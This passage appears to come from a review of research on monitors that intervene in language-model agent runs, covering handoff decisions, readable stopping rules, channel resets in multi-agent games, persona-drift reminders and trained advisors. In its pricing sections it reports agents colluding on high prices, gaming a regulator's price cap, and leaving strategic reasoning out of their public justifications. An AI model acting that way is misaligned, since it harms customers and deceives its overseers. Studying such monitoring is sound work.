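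The same models also acted as informed teachers, who saw the whole attempt, the final answer and whether it was correct before deciding whether to intervene. They intervened in 54% of the episodes, typically a little over halfway through, and in fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. Their net gain was 30 points per intervention. Chance can explain more of this gain, because nearly all of these attempts had failed.

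Knowing the outcome mainly helped the teachers decide when not to intervene. By the same rough calculation, informed teachers corrected just under a third of the wrong answers on which they intervened, a smaller share than uninformed teachers. Averaged over all episodes, the uninformed teachers added about 18 points and the informed ones about 16. The comparison is imprecise, partly because the researchers had to drop 23% of the informed teachers' interventions. In most of those cases, they could not locate where the teacher had chosen to intervene.

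### How people judged the same cases

Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Half read the student's reasoning in 50-character pieces, as the models had. They intervened in 74% of the episodes, while the models intervened in 94% on the same puzzles. They also waited longer, intervening on average 74% of the way through, compared with 24% for the models. The other half read the whole attempt first and behaved similarly.

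In one puzzle, the word BEETROOT turned into YOURSELF a few letters at a time, and the answer was "Be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 intervened when the student had only begun to describe the list, and explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". A person who had read much more of the student's reasoning told the student to say the phrase aloud. In another puzzle, the student claimed that "brink" has no letter i, and a person pointed out that it does and told the student to try again.

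The models generally gave away more of the solution than people did. When the models read in pieces, 14.2% of their messages contained the full solution and another 45.1% came close, compared with 5.4% and 29.7% of people's messages. This may be why, on the faulty code, the student gained more from the messages when it had to answer at once (24 points) than when it could reason further (17 points). In mathematics the student gained more when it could reason further, so there it needed to work with the advice rather than just copy it.

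People also intervened for reasons other than a wrong answer. The student had solved six of the 30 puzzles correctly. Informed models never intervened on these, but people who had read the whole attempt did so in 12 of 30 episodes, sometimes to praise the student and sometimes to correct a faulty step. The study compares when and how people and models intervened, but not whose messages led to more correct answers.

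The help did not carry over to new problems. The researchers generated new problems requiring the same skills as earlier ones and let the student first read the earlier problem, the teacher's message and its own revised answer. Accuracy was two points lower in mathematics and four points lower in code than without this preparation, and four points higher in brain teasers. None of these changes was reliable, and reading its own unaided attempt had almost the same effect. Because the student's underlying model never changed, the test measures whether a model can use an old hint as an example, not whether it learns over time.

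### Two runs with the same risk

Many monitors, like the critic of Vasudev and colleagues, estimate the probability that the run will fail and intervene when it passes a threshold. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this probability is the wrong basis for the decision, because it describes what happens if the agent continues but not what would happen if the monitor intervened.

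Suppose two runs both have an 82% risk of failure. In run A, the agent has misread an error message. In run B, it has overwritten the only copy of a file it needs. The monitor can let the agent continue, hand the task to a stronger model, or quit. Suppose also that success is worth 1, continuing costs 0.25 and a handoff costs 0.30, and that the stronger model would succeed 80% of the time in run A but only 10% in run B.

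| Action | Expected result in run A | Expected result in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07 | 0.18 − 0.25 = −0.07 |
| Hand off | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The monitor should hand off run A and quit run B, but a rule based only on the 82% has to treat them alike. If the two kinds of run are equally common, the best such a rule can do is hand off both, which yields 0.15 per run on average. A monitor that could tell them apart would average 0.25.

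The general version needs little more notation. At a prefix h, let Q(a, h) be the expected result of taking action a, costs included. For an intervention i, Q(i, h) is the intervention value, and its advantage is

Q(i, h) − Q(continue, h)

The advantage of the handoff is 0.57 in run A and −0.13 in run B. If the monitor can only continue or intervene, it should intervene when the advantage is positive. If it can also quit, it has to compare the values of all its options. In run B, the negative advantage rules out a handoff but doesn't show that quitting is better than continuing. The break-even failure rate comes from a similar comparison, averaged over a set of tasks instead of made at one prefix.

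Zhang and colleagues call a score sufficient if some rule that uses only the score always chooses a best action. If a score is not sufficient, even the best rule based on it earns less than a monitor that knows all the values. In the example, the difference is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 per run. Better estimates of the failure probability cannot recover that loss, because the estimate of 82% is already correct for both runs.

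### Why recalibration does not help

A developer with a disappointing score may try to recalibrate it, as Vasudev and colleagues did with their critic's scores. Common methods apply an increasing function to every score. This keeps the scores in the same order, so a threshold can select only groups of runs that a threshold could have selected before. For example, if runs A and B both score 0.82 and recalibration changes 0.82 to 0.64, both runs then score 0.64, and no threshold can separate them.

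Zhang and colleagues checked this on ALFWorld, the household tasks described earlier. Recalibrating the agent's stated confidence cut its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but even with new thresholds, the monitor's decisions were no better. When they recalibrated a failure score with another method, which gave some different scores the same value, the decisions became worse.

The argument has two limits. First, recalibration changes a monitor's behaviour if the developer leaves the threshold where it was, which is why GLM-4.7 received far fewer interventions with calibrated scores in Vasudev and colleagues' tests. Second, a rule that combines probabilities with costs needs accurate probabilities. In the example, an error in the 82% would make the calculated value of continuing wrong.

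### Replaying a prefix to try each action

Ordinary logs cannot supply the intervention value, because they record only what happened after the action that the system took. Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing results by prefix replay:

1. Let the agent attempt a task alone and record the run.
2. Start the task again and repeat the recorded steps up to a chosen prefix, discarding the replay if anything differs from the original.
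3. From that prefix, let the agent continue to the end. From an identical copy, carry out the intervention.
4. Record both results, and count quitting as zero.
5. Train a predictor on these results, using only information available at the prefix.

This resembles the previous section's design for testing messages from a shared prefix, but its purpose is to train the monitor. Once deployed, the monitor decides in 1.4 milliseconds from 26 simple features, such as the number of steps so far, the type of the latest action and the agent's stated confidence, without trying anything out.

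The agents ran on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run scored 1 for success or −1 for failure, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. In the first experiments, the handoff went to a planning program built into ALFWorld, which finishes the task unless the agent has made it impossible or too few steps remain. Real monitors have no such helper, but the researchers used it so that poor help would not hide the difference between good and bad handoff decisions.

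The study measured regret, which is the result of the best action at a prefix minus the result of the monitor's chosen action, averaged over all test prefixes. Perfect decisions have zero regret. To isolate the effect of the training target, the study changed only what the predictor learned to predict and kept the features, predictor type and threshold-setting method the same. It made this comparison on a main set of prefixes and on a second set taken mostly from the middle of runs.

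| What the predictor learned to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, mid-run set |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The advantage of the handoff | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The value of the handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| The values of both continuing and handing off | 0.069 | 0.095 |

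The last row uses two numbers, so it needed a different decision rule. Among the other rows, regret on the main set fell from 0.51 to 0.09 when the predictor was trained to predict the value of the handoff instead of the risk of failure. Predicting the advantage worked less well, probably because a single difference cannot show when to quit. A low handoff value can indicate that the agent should quit, because the agent usually can't finish a task that even the planner can't finish.

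Poorly chosen thresholds do not explain the result. Even when the researchers used the test results to choose the failure score's thresholds, its regret was 0.275, compared with 0.110 for their main controller, which reads the features directly and had no access to the test results. Among prefixes with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, with the two kinds mixed along the whole range. On the mid-run set, a monitor triggered by the failure score had a regret of 0.286, which was worse than the 0.263 from handing off every time.

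The result depends on how the help works. When the planner sometimes made random moves, the predictors trained on its results kept their lead. But when it made only two or three moves and the run then ended, predicting the value of the handoff had higher regret than predicting failure (0.316 against 0.232 for two moves). Only the predictor that learned both values still did better than predicting failure. A hint is also brief help, so estimating both values is probably best for a monitor that gives advice too.

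### An online test with a real handoff

Stored prefixes cannot show how a monitor's decisions affect the rest of a run, so Zhang and colleagues tested their monitors on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, where GPT-5.4 finished the task after a handoff. They had trained the monitors on replays with GPT-5.4 as the helper and changed nothing during the test.

| Monitor | Handed off | Solved | Failed | Quit | Average result |
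|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Triggered by the failure score | 48.0% | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | −0.146 |
| Trained on intervention results | 35.0% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.020 |

The monitor trained on intervention results handed off less often than the failure-score monitor (35% against 48%) and solved more tasks (45% against 37%). It also solved more than the policy of always handing off, so it must have let the small agent finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed. It did better than the failure-score monitor in all six groups of 50 tasks. If the two were equally good, one of them would do better in all six groups about 3% of the time.

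Because a failure subtracts as much from the score as a success adds, quitting every task after one step would score −0.010, almost as high as the best monitor. The two monitors rank the same without that penalty. When failures in the same runs count as zero, the monitor trained on intervention results scores about 0.29 and the one with the failure score about 0.21.

Unlike the earlier comparison, this test does not isolate the effect of the training target, because the two monitors also read different information when deciding. The better monitor may have benefited from choosing its handoffs well, quitting at the right moments, or both. Zhang and colleagues note that they have not tested changing only the training target with a real helper, or compared monitors allowed the same number of handoffs.

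### When better decisions add little

Estimating the value of an intervention helps only if the intervention works on some runs and not on others. ALFWorld meets both conditions, while the other tests meet them less well. The table compares a monitor that intervenes based on a failure score with the controller trained on intervention results.

| Test | Intervention | Regret with the failure score | Regret when trained on intervention results |
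|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The planner finishes the task | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | Three correct moves, then the agent resumes | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | The same model answers again, using a calculator | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotPotQA | The same model answers again, after a search | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The gain on HotPotQA could be due to chance, and the gain on GSM8K is small. To check whether the intervention was too weak for any monitor to use well, the researchers recalculated the results as if the second answer were always correct. On GSM8K, the monitor's advantage over the failure score grew from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited the monitor. On HotPotQA, the advantage grew only from 0.043 to 0.052.

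The recalculation also shows when a failure score is the right trigger. In these two tests, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −0.5, and each intervention subtracts 0.10. If the probability of failure is p, continuing is worth (1 − p) − 0.5p, or 1 − 1.5p. An intervention that always succeeds is worth 0.90, so the monitor should intervene whenever p is greater than 1/15, about 7%. A failure score is enough if interventions work equally well on every run, but it misleads when the runs most likely to fail are also the ones that intervening can't fix.

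When the available help is very weak, the best decision is not to intervene, because better timing cannot make an unhelpful message useful. In a pilot on eight ALFWorld prefixes, the only help was a prompt for the agent's own model to reflect or make a new plan. Prompting did better than letting the agent continue at no more than one of the eight prefixes, and every monitor trained on the results chose to quit. The pilot is tiny, but its results agree with those of Huang and colleagues on self-correction and Vasudev and colleagues on warnings.

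### The cost of trying every action

Trying both actions takes about twice as long as letting the agent continue. Replaying to the middle of a run adds more time, and collecting each of the eight parts of the mid-run set took between 4 and 17 hours. Developers can save much of this time by choosing which actions to try. In another ALFWorld experiment, with four possible actions, the researchers tried the extra actions only where the predictor was least certain. This used a quarter of the trials needed to try every action everywhere and gave 92% of the improvement.

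Running each action once was precise enough. When the researchers repeated both actions five times at 72 ALFWorld prefixes, the best action changed at three, mostly where the two actions' values had been nearly equal.

The stricter requirement is an environment that the developer can restore to an earlier state, as in the tests that continue from a shared prefix. If that is impossible, the developer could randomly switch interventions on and off, as Meta did with Wink, and compare the results of similar prefixes. This method needs many more runs because it never shows how the same run would have gone both with and without the intervention.

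### Readable rules

Zhang and colleagues' predictors combine 200 decision trees, so a developer cannot easily see why a monitor that uses them stopped a run. *Learn then Bet* describes a monitor made of readable rules, with a mathematical limit on how often it stops runs that would have succeeded.

The method starts with 5,356 yes-or-no conditions that a program can check at every step, such as whether the agent has repeated a failed action at least twice in the last five steps. A rule combines conditions and holds when all of them are true. The monitor fires at a step if any of its rules holds. A search program adds and removes conditions and rules to find a set that fires on a small share of the steps in successful runs and a large share in failed ones.

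The researchers applied this to a coding agent running on Ministral 3 8B, a small model, and learned from its attempts at 180 SWE-bench Lite tasks. The search produced seven rules. One holds when at least eight repeated failed actions have occurred in the last 50 steps, which is an obvious sign of trouble. Another holds when the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps earlier, which is true of almost any run near its start. A third requires, among other things, that the agent has repeated fewer than two actions in its first 50 steps, which seems healthy. Because the rules are readable, a developer can notice these oddities and question whether the rules will work for other tasks.

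### Betting against the agent

Because individual rules often fire in good runs, the monitor does not stop a run the first time one does. It keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. At every step it multiplies the total by

e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

Here X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 otherwise, p is a reference firing rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. In the experiment, p was 0.78 and λ was about 0.33. Each step therefore multiplies the evidence by 1.066 if the monitor fires and by 0.768 if it does not. When the evidence reaches 100, the system stops the run.

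The total behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the monitor will fire on more than 78% of the steps. If it fires exactly 78% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.78 × 1.066 + 0.22 × 0.768, which is 1, so the gambler has no edge. A gambler who starts with 1 and has no edge has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the game lasts. The 1% limit therefore covers the whole run, whereas a monitor that ran a separate test at each step, each with a 1% chance of error, would have hundreds of opportunities for a false alarm.

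The monitor is slow because it is cautious. A step on which it doesn't fire cancels the evidence from about four on which it does, so the evidence grows only if the monitor fires on more than about 81% of steps. Even if it fires on every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach 100, so the monitor can never stop a run before step 73, although its settings allow it to do so from step 50.

### What the guarantee assumes

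The limit on false alarms would be 1% if every successful run stayed below the reference rate, but the method allows exceptions. The search may leave 10% of the successful training runs above the lower of two learned rates, 0.68, and 60% of the failed ones below the higher, 0.88. The reference rate is halfway between the two. If the researchers knew that at least 90% of all successful runs stayed below the reference rate, the limit on false alarms would be 10% plus 1%, or 11%.

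The researchers know this only for the training runs, so the guarantee for new runs needs two further assumptions. The first is that new successful runs resemble old successful ones, and new failed runs resemble old failed ones, closely enough that nobody could tell from the data which came first. An update to the agent or a new kind of task could break this assumption. The second is stability, meaning that leaving one run out of the training data, or swapping some runs for similar ones, rarely changes the monitor's behaviour much. The researchers verified the mathematics with a proof-checking program, but whether these assumptions hold in practice is still an open question.

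The guarantee also depends on the number of successful runs, and only 34 of the 180 training runs had succeeded. Even assuming perfect stability, the simplified formula in *Learn then Bet* then limits false alarms only to about 36% at 95% confidence, before adding the contribution from the betting. The exact formula may give a somewhat tighter limit, but a developer who wants a useful guarantee needs far more successful runs than this experiment had.

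### Fewer tokens and fewer solutions

On 120 further tasks, the agent solved 22 without the monitor. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false positive rate of 13.6%. With only 22 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

Stopping these runs saved 34.46% of the tokens. The share of finished runs that solved their task rose from 18.33% to 21.59%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the developer would do with the saved tokens. A developer with a fixed list of 120 tasks loses three solutions, while one with more tasks than the budget covers could spend the savings on those tasks and, if they were similar, get about 32% more solutions per token.

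Two runs on Django tasks show how poorly the monitor's rules distinguish runs that will fail from runs that will succeed. One agent kept repeating an edit that failed because the text it was trying to replace was not in the file. The other changed a setting for uploaded files and had shown by step 28 that both kinds of upload behaved correctly, but then had trouble running the project's tests. The monitor fired on every step of both runs and stopped both at step 73. Without the intervention, the first run would have failed and the second would have succeeded. Submitting the second agent's patch at that point, instead of discarding the run, might have preserved the solution.

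The rules were trained on whether each run failed, the same target that did so badly in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. That target does less harm here because this monitor can only stop a run. Stopping has the same value in every run, so the decision depends only on how likely the agent is to succeed and how much more it will spend. *Learn then Bet* also suggests using an alarm to pass the task to a more capable model. A developer who did this would need to know which failing runs that model could still save.

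## Intervening in conversations and in groups of agents

An agent working alone mostly has to cope with its own mistakes. In a group, agents also read each other's messages, and if one states something false, the rest may build on it. Each participant may know only part of the facts, so none of them can check the whole exchange. A monitor can check it only by reading everyone's messages, as SupervisorAgent does when it suspects wasted effort.

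Things can also go wrong when there is no task to fail. A model playing a character can gradually slip out of the role, and two agents setting prices for competing firms can end up overcharging customers, even though no single message or price is clearly wrong. Messages between agents can also spread this kind of behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that agents selling goods in a simulated market were more inclined to collude when they could message each other directly.

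### Resetting the shared channel

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tested a monitor on a two-agent detective game. One agent, Accuser, knows what the culprit looks like but cannot see the suspects. The other, Intel, sees all ten suspects but does not know which one is the culprit. Accuser asks Intel about the suspects' features, and the game ends when Accuser names someone or after 31 turns. If Intel misreports the culprit's hair as short, Accuser will rule out the culprit, however carefully it reasons.

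The monitor measures how certain an agent was each time it wrote a suspect's number, without interpreting the messages. It uses the probabilities that the agent's model gave to the possible next words. One measure is entropy, the sum of −p·ln(p) over those words. If the model gives one suspect 98% and another 2%, the entropy is about 0.10, and if it gives each of them 50%, the entropy is 0.69. A small classifier combines such measures with the turn number to estimate the game's chance of success. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the system deletes the conversation and restarts the game with the same suspects.

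Barbi and colleagues trained the classifiers on 210 games, used another 90 to choose the best classifier and threshold, and tested the result on 180 more. Accuser and Intel had separate monitors, and each could trigger one reset, or two in another condition. The table shows the results for agents running on Qwen-2.5-72B.

| Intervention | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 23.9 |
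| Best monitor resets the channel | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Best monitor, with a second reset allowed | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Second-best monitor resets the channel | 69.3% | 34.0 |
| Worst monitor resets the channel | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| The system resets the channel at random moments | 62.5% | 34.3 |
| Best monitor resets only the flagged agent's step | 56.6% | 20.1 |

The worst monitor is a useful control because it triggered the same kind of reset as the best monitor, and games with either lasted about as long. Agents with the worst monitor won only 2.2 points more than agents without a monitor, a difference chance could explain, and did no better than agents with random resets. Extra turns and a fresh start therefore cannot account for most of the best monitor's ten-point gain, which depended on which games it restarted and when. Agents won more games in each of the four test runs with the best monitor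 than in any of the four with random resets, even though the researchers had tuned the frequency of the random resets to work as well as possible.

A restart helps only if the abandoned game was less likely to succeed than a new one. New games succeed about 60% of the time, so restarting games at random gains little. Much of the monitor's benefit seems to have come from restarting games that would have ended without an accusation. The published success rates imply that about 23% of games ended this way with no monitor, 19% with random resets and 14% with the best monitor.

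This monitor's timing was clearly better than random, unlike the critic's in Vasudev and colleagues' tests. This may be partly because Barbi and colleagues chose the monitor that would catch the most failing games while interrupting the fewest successful ones, rather than the one with the best general score for predicting failure. The restarted game also has the same suspects, so a monitor that merely recognised hard games would have gained little from restarting them. The interventions differ too, because a reset removes faulty messages, whereas a warning adds text to them.

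When only the flagged agent's step was reset, the win rate was 3.2 points lower than with no intervention, a difference that could be due to chance. It was also more than 13 points lower than with a channel reset, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. The larger gap probably arises because the false message stays in the conversation and misleads the agent again. A channel reset also gives the agents a new allowance of turns, which may explain part of the gap.

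The researchers read 50 flagged moments from games played by another model, Llama-3.1-70B, to see what had set off the alarm. In 48% of them an agent had shared false information, and in 16% it kept asking about the same suspect. In 8% an agent had lost track of its role, and in 4% Accuser had forgotten something Intel had told it. The remaining 24% showed no visible fault and may have been false alarms.

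The monitor helped less in a second version of the game, in which every agent sees all the suspects, holds a few facts about the culprit and can make the accusation. Over four runs, Qwen-2.5-72B won an average of about 62% of these games without a monitor, 64% with random resets and 66% with the monitor. The difference between random resets and the monitor is too small to show that the monitor's timing mattered.

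A monitor cannot undo every action. In GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish from a shared lake and then discuss how much to take next time, the monitor cannot put fish back. It can only delete the latest discussion and have the agents repeat it, without telling them. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the fish stock survived all 12 rounds in 11 of 20 games with the monitor and 7 of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With GPT-4o, the stock survived every game either way, and the agents used it somewhat more efficiently with the monitor (76.0%) than without it (69.1%).

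The monitor takes little computation, but it needs the agent's word probabilities, which some providers do not reveal. Training it also requires past games that include both successes and failures. Barbi and colleagues could not train it for two weaker models in GovSim because those models almost never succeeded.

### Reminders on a fixed schedule

In a long conversation, a model may gradually stop following its initial instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Drift No More?*, using models that played customers of a shop or an airline. Each simulated customer had a profile and a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and talked to a service agent.

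They measured drift by comparing the model's probabilities for its next word with GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. If the tested model gives a word the probability q and GPT-4.1 gives it p, the divergence is the sum of q·ln(q/p) over all possible words, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Because this measures resemblance to GPT-4.1 rather than obedience to instructions, they also had another model, o1, rate from 1 to 5 how well each reply suited the customer's profile, goal and situation.

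In the reminder condition, the system restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 of every conversation, with no monitor choosing when to intervene. The average rating rose from 2.84 to 3.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 2.86 to 3.38 for Qwen2-7B and from 2.69 to 3.42 for Llama-3.1-70B. Divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12%. The experiment had no placebo message, so other messages at those turns might have helped as much.

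Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift levels off, and that reminders can lower the level at which it settles. They estimated this level from a second task, in which a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while new instructions pushed it to be more casual. They compared the divergence at each turn with how much it changed by the next. When divergence was high, it tended to fall, which they interpret as a force pulling the model back.

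That pattern is weak evidence of such a force. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would also tend to follow an unusually high one, and a line fitted to the changes would have a slope of −1. The slopes for Llama-3.1-70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. The estimated level for this model also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each conversation had only eight turns, which is short for judging where drift will settle.

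### Fixed or triggered reminders

The ADHD role-play in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared intervening on a fixed schedule with intervening based on judges' ratings, using four models and 1,200 conversations. The judges rated how strongly the student character's latest messages showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. A falling score meant the model was losing its character. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and had not levelled off by the end. The researchers suggest that simulated customers may drift less because the other speaker's questions keep bringing up the goal, but they did not test this.

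Under the adaptive schedule, the system intervened whenever the score had moved by about 4.3 points or more from its value after the first four turns. The message was either the full description of the student or a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. In another adaptive condition, a monitor model wrote a new instruction each time on which behaviour the model playing the student should show more or less of. The monitor's input was the description, the last four messages and a list of the 18 symptoms with their early and current ratings.

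| When the system intervened | What it sent | Final score | Reduction in the later rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing | 7.6 | – |
| Fixed schedule | Short reminder | 10.9 | 22% |
| Fixed schedule | Full description | 13.2 | 35% |
| When the score had drifted | Short reminder | 10.6 | 27% |
| When the score had drifted | Full description | 12.9 | 38% |
| When the score had drifted | Instruction written by the monitor | 18.9 | 87% |

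When the message was the same, timing it by the score gave no reliable overall advantage over the fixed schedule. Adaptive timing also sent more messages, typically five short reminders or four full descriptions per conversation, compared with three messages under the fixed schedule. The trigger fired only after the model had drifted, while the fixed schedule could intervene earlier. A less sensitive trigger might do better, so the result applies to this trigger and not to adaptive timing in general.

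The results probably differ from those of the detective game because the problem was more common in the role-play and an unnecessary intervention did less harm. Most of the detective games would have been won anyway, and a reset at the wrong moment throws away a good game. In the role-play, the average score fell steadily, so almost any moment was suitable for a reminder, and an unneeded reminder did little damage.

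The content of the message mattered more. The full description slowed drift somewhat more than the short reminder did, though the difference was not reliable when the researchers analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately. The effect of either message may have been brief, because the system removed the message after the model's next reply. Under the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals that included a full description and fell by 5.2 points over the others. The 5.2-point fall exaggerates the contrast because it includes the steep decline before the first intervention.

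The monitor's own instructions had by far the largest effect, but the scoring favoured them. The monitor saw the ratings of the 18 symptoms and told the model how to return them to their early levels, and the judges then measured success on the same 18 symptoms. The model may have learned to display those symptoms without becoming a more convincing student. Because the early ratings were the target, the method would also preserve any mistake in how the model played the student at the start. The monitor also had more information than the standard messages contained, and the researchers tested its instructions only with adaptive timing. They conclude that monitoring seems more useful for deciding what to correct than when to intervene, and they call for tests of each component.

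### Pricing agents under a regulator

Drift can also arise between agents that never send each other messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), language-model agents set prices for competing firms and quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. In the main experiment, two agents set prices for 300 rounds, seeing only past prices and their own sales and profits. The competitive level is the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

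In *Oversight is Not Compliance* (2026), Anto and Vazquez put a regulator into a repeated two-seller market of this kind. They compared passive logging, which only records what the agents do; one-shot revision, which gives an agent one chance to change its price; and a hard veto, which blocks the price. No mode was best for every model, and the ranking reversed between models.

| Model | Outcome | How its notes treated the regulator's price cap |
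|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A veto brought prices to the competitive benchmark | As something it had discovered about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision pushed prices past the benchmark | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Prices stayed above the benchmark in every mode | As a limit to stay just below |

On average across the models, the veto lowered an index of excess pricing by 0.89 and revision lowered it by 0.46, apparently compared with passive logging. However, the veto was not the best mode for DeepSeek-Chat V3 and did not bring GPT-5.4 mini to competitive prices. If an agent keeps each price just below a cap, a monitor that checks one price at a time would have nothing to block, even though the market remains too expensive.

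Anto and Vazquez compared the agents' private notes, their public justifications and a form on which they had to declare their strategy. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed how an agent understood the rule. The public justifications sometimes left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and the notes themselves sometimes did not make the strategy clear.

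Pricing agents can reason honestly and still charge high prices. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares the factors that pricing agents claimed to consider with those that actually drove their prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's stated reasons matched its behaviour better than those of any other model tested, but its prices were still above the competitive level. A monitor that looks for deception in each agent's reasoning could therefore approve every agent and miss high prices across the market.

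High prices alone do not prove collusion, however. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how each seller would respond if the other charged less. In a cartel, a seller that was undercut would lower its own price enough to make the undercutting unprofitable. A researcher can test this by forcing one agent to lower its price and observing how the other responds. A regulator that wants to protect customers may care about high prices whatever their cause, but the cause affects which intervention will work.

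### Is passive logging a control?

Passive logging doesn't alter the prices agents set, so it resembles a pass-through control. It works as one only if the agents behave as they would without a regulator. In their abstract, Anto and Vazquez don't mention an arm without oversight or what they told the agents about the logging. Their results can show the effects of revision and the veto compared with logging, but not whether logging itself influenced the prices agents set.

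Logging alone could have lowered prices if the agents knew about it. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran a similar market with DeepSeek-V3.1. One arm had no regulator, and in another the only intervention was a warning in the agents' instructions that the market was being monitored. The warning reduced prices, but not to the competitive benchmark. If Anto and Vazquez's agents received a similar notice, logging had already lowered their prices somewhat, and the measured effects of revision and the veto don't include that reduction.

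Garra's arm without a regulator also shows how much the baseline depends on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions stressed protecting profits, average prices exceeded the benchmark in 76% of 21 runs. When they mentioned exploration and said that lower prices sell more, average prices exceeded it in only 29% of runs, and the average price was already below the benchmark. A regulator added to that second market could appear to have made prices competitive even if it had no effect.

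The interventions that worked best in Garra's tests changed what an agent earned by charging more, rather than giving it advice or warnings, so they did not depend on how it interpreted a message. Deducting expected damages from the profits of agents that overcharged brought prices close to the benchmark and removed the reliable difference between the two sets of instructions. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random pushed prices below the benchmark calculated for that market.

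The two agents in these markets also influence each other. Garra found that when one charged a high price, the other usually did too, so an intervention aimed at one agent can change the behaviour of both. The results from the 42 agents in 21 runs are therefore not independent, so Garra compared run averages.

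## Training a monitor to give useful advice

In most of the systems described so far, the advice came from a prompted general-purpose model or a list of stock messages. A developer can instead train a small model, the advisor, to write advice that improves a particular agent's results. The agent's own model stays unchanged, so this approach also works with commercial models that customers cannot retrain.

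Advice is good if the agent does better with it than it would have without it. This is hard to judge because a run usually yields only one result, at the end. Suppose an agent receives three messages in 20 steps and completes its task. The first message may have prevented a mistake, the second may have wasted two steps, and the agent might have succeeded without any of them. The developer sees only that the agent succeeded and has to decide how much each message contributed.

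### Rewarding whole runs

The simplest solution is to credit every message with the final result and rely on a large number of runs to average out the errors. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, do this with a standard training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The advisor reads a task and writes several alternative pieces of advice.
2. The agent attempts the task once with each of them.
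3. Attempt i earns a reward R_i, and its advice gets the score A_i = (R_i − m)/s, where m is the average reward of the group and s is its standard deviation.
4. Training makes advice with a positive score more likely and advice with a negative score less likely.

For instance, if two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advice given in each successful attempt scores about +1.7, and the advice in each failed attempt scores about −0.6. In longer tasks the advisor sends several messages per run, and each message gets that run's reward.

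The tasks were filing taxes, fixing bugs in one Python library, and translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The advisors were small open models from the Qwen family. In the bug-fixing task, the advisor sent a message every five steps. The reward was 0 for an unsolved bug and 0.5 + 0.5·(40 − steps)/40 for a solved one, so faster fixes scored higher.

| Measure | Agent | No advisor | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
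|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tax results | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Similarity to the reference translation | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Bugs fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Steps per bug | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

In the tax test, the agent answered, read the advice and answered again. The gain must have come from the advisor's training rather than the second attempt alone, because accuracy fell by almost 13 points when the advisor was untrained and the agent still answered twice. The test set had only 25 tax cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

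Training also made the advice shorter. For a bug in a property called "statistics", the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan that included a guess at the fix, while the trained advisor gave the agent a command to search the code for that word.

Training an advisor on 200 examples for 20 rounds, with eight attempts at each example per round, takes 32,000 calls to the agent. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained each advisor with a cheap agent and then attached it to a stronger one. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the tax cases rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. Gemini 3 Pro fixed bugs in 26.3 steps instead of 31.7, a 17% reduction, and its success rate did not fall. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 24.6%, which matches the result for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

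### Comparing messages from the same prefix

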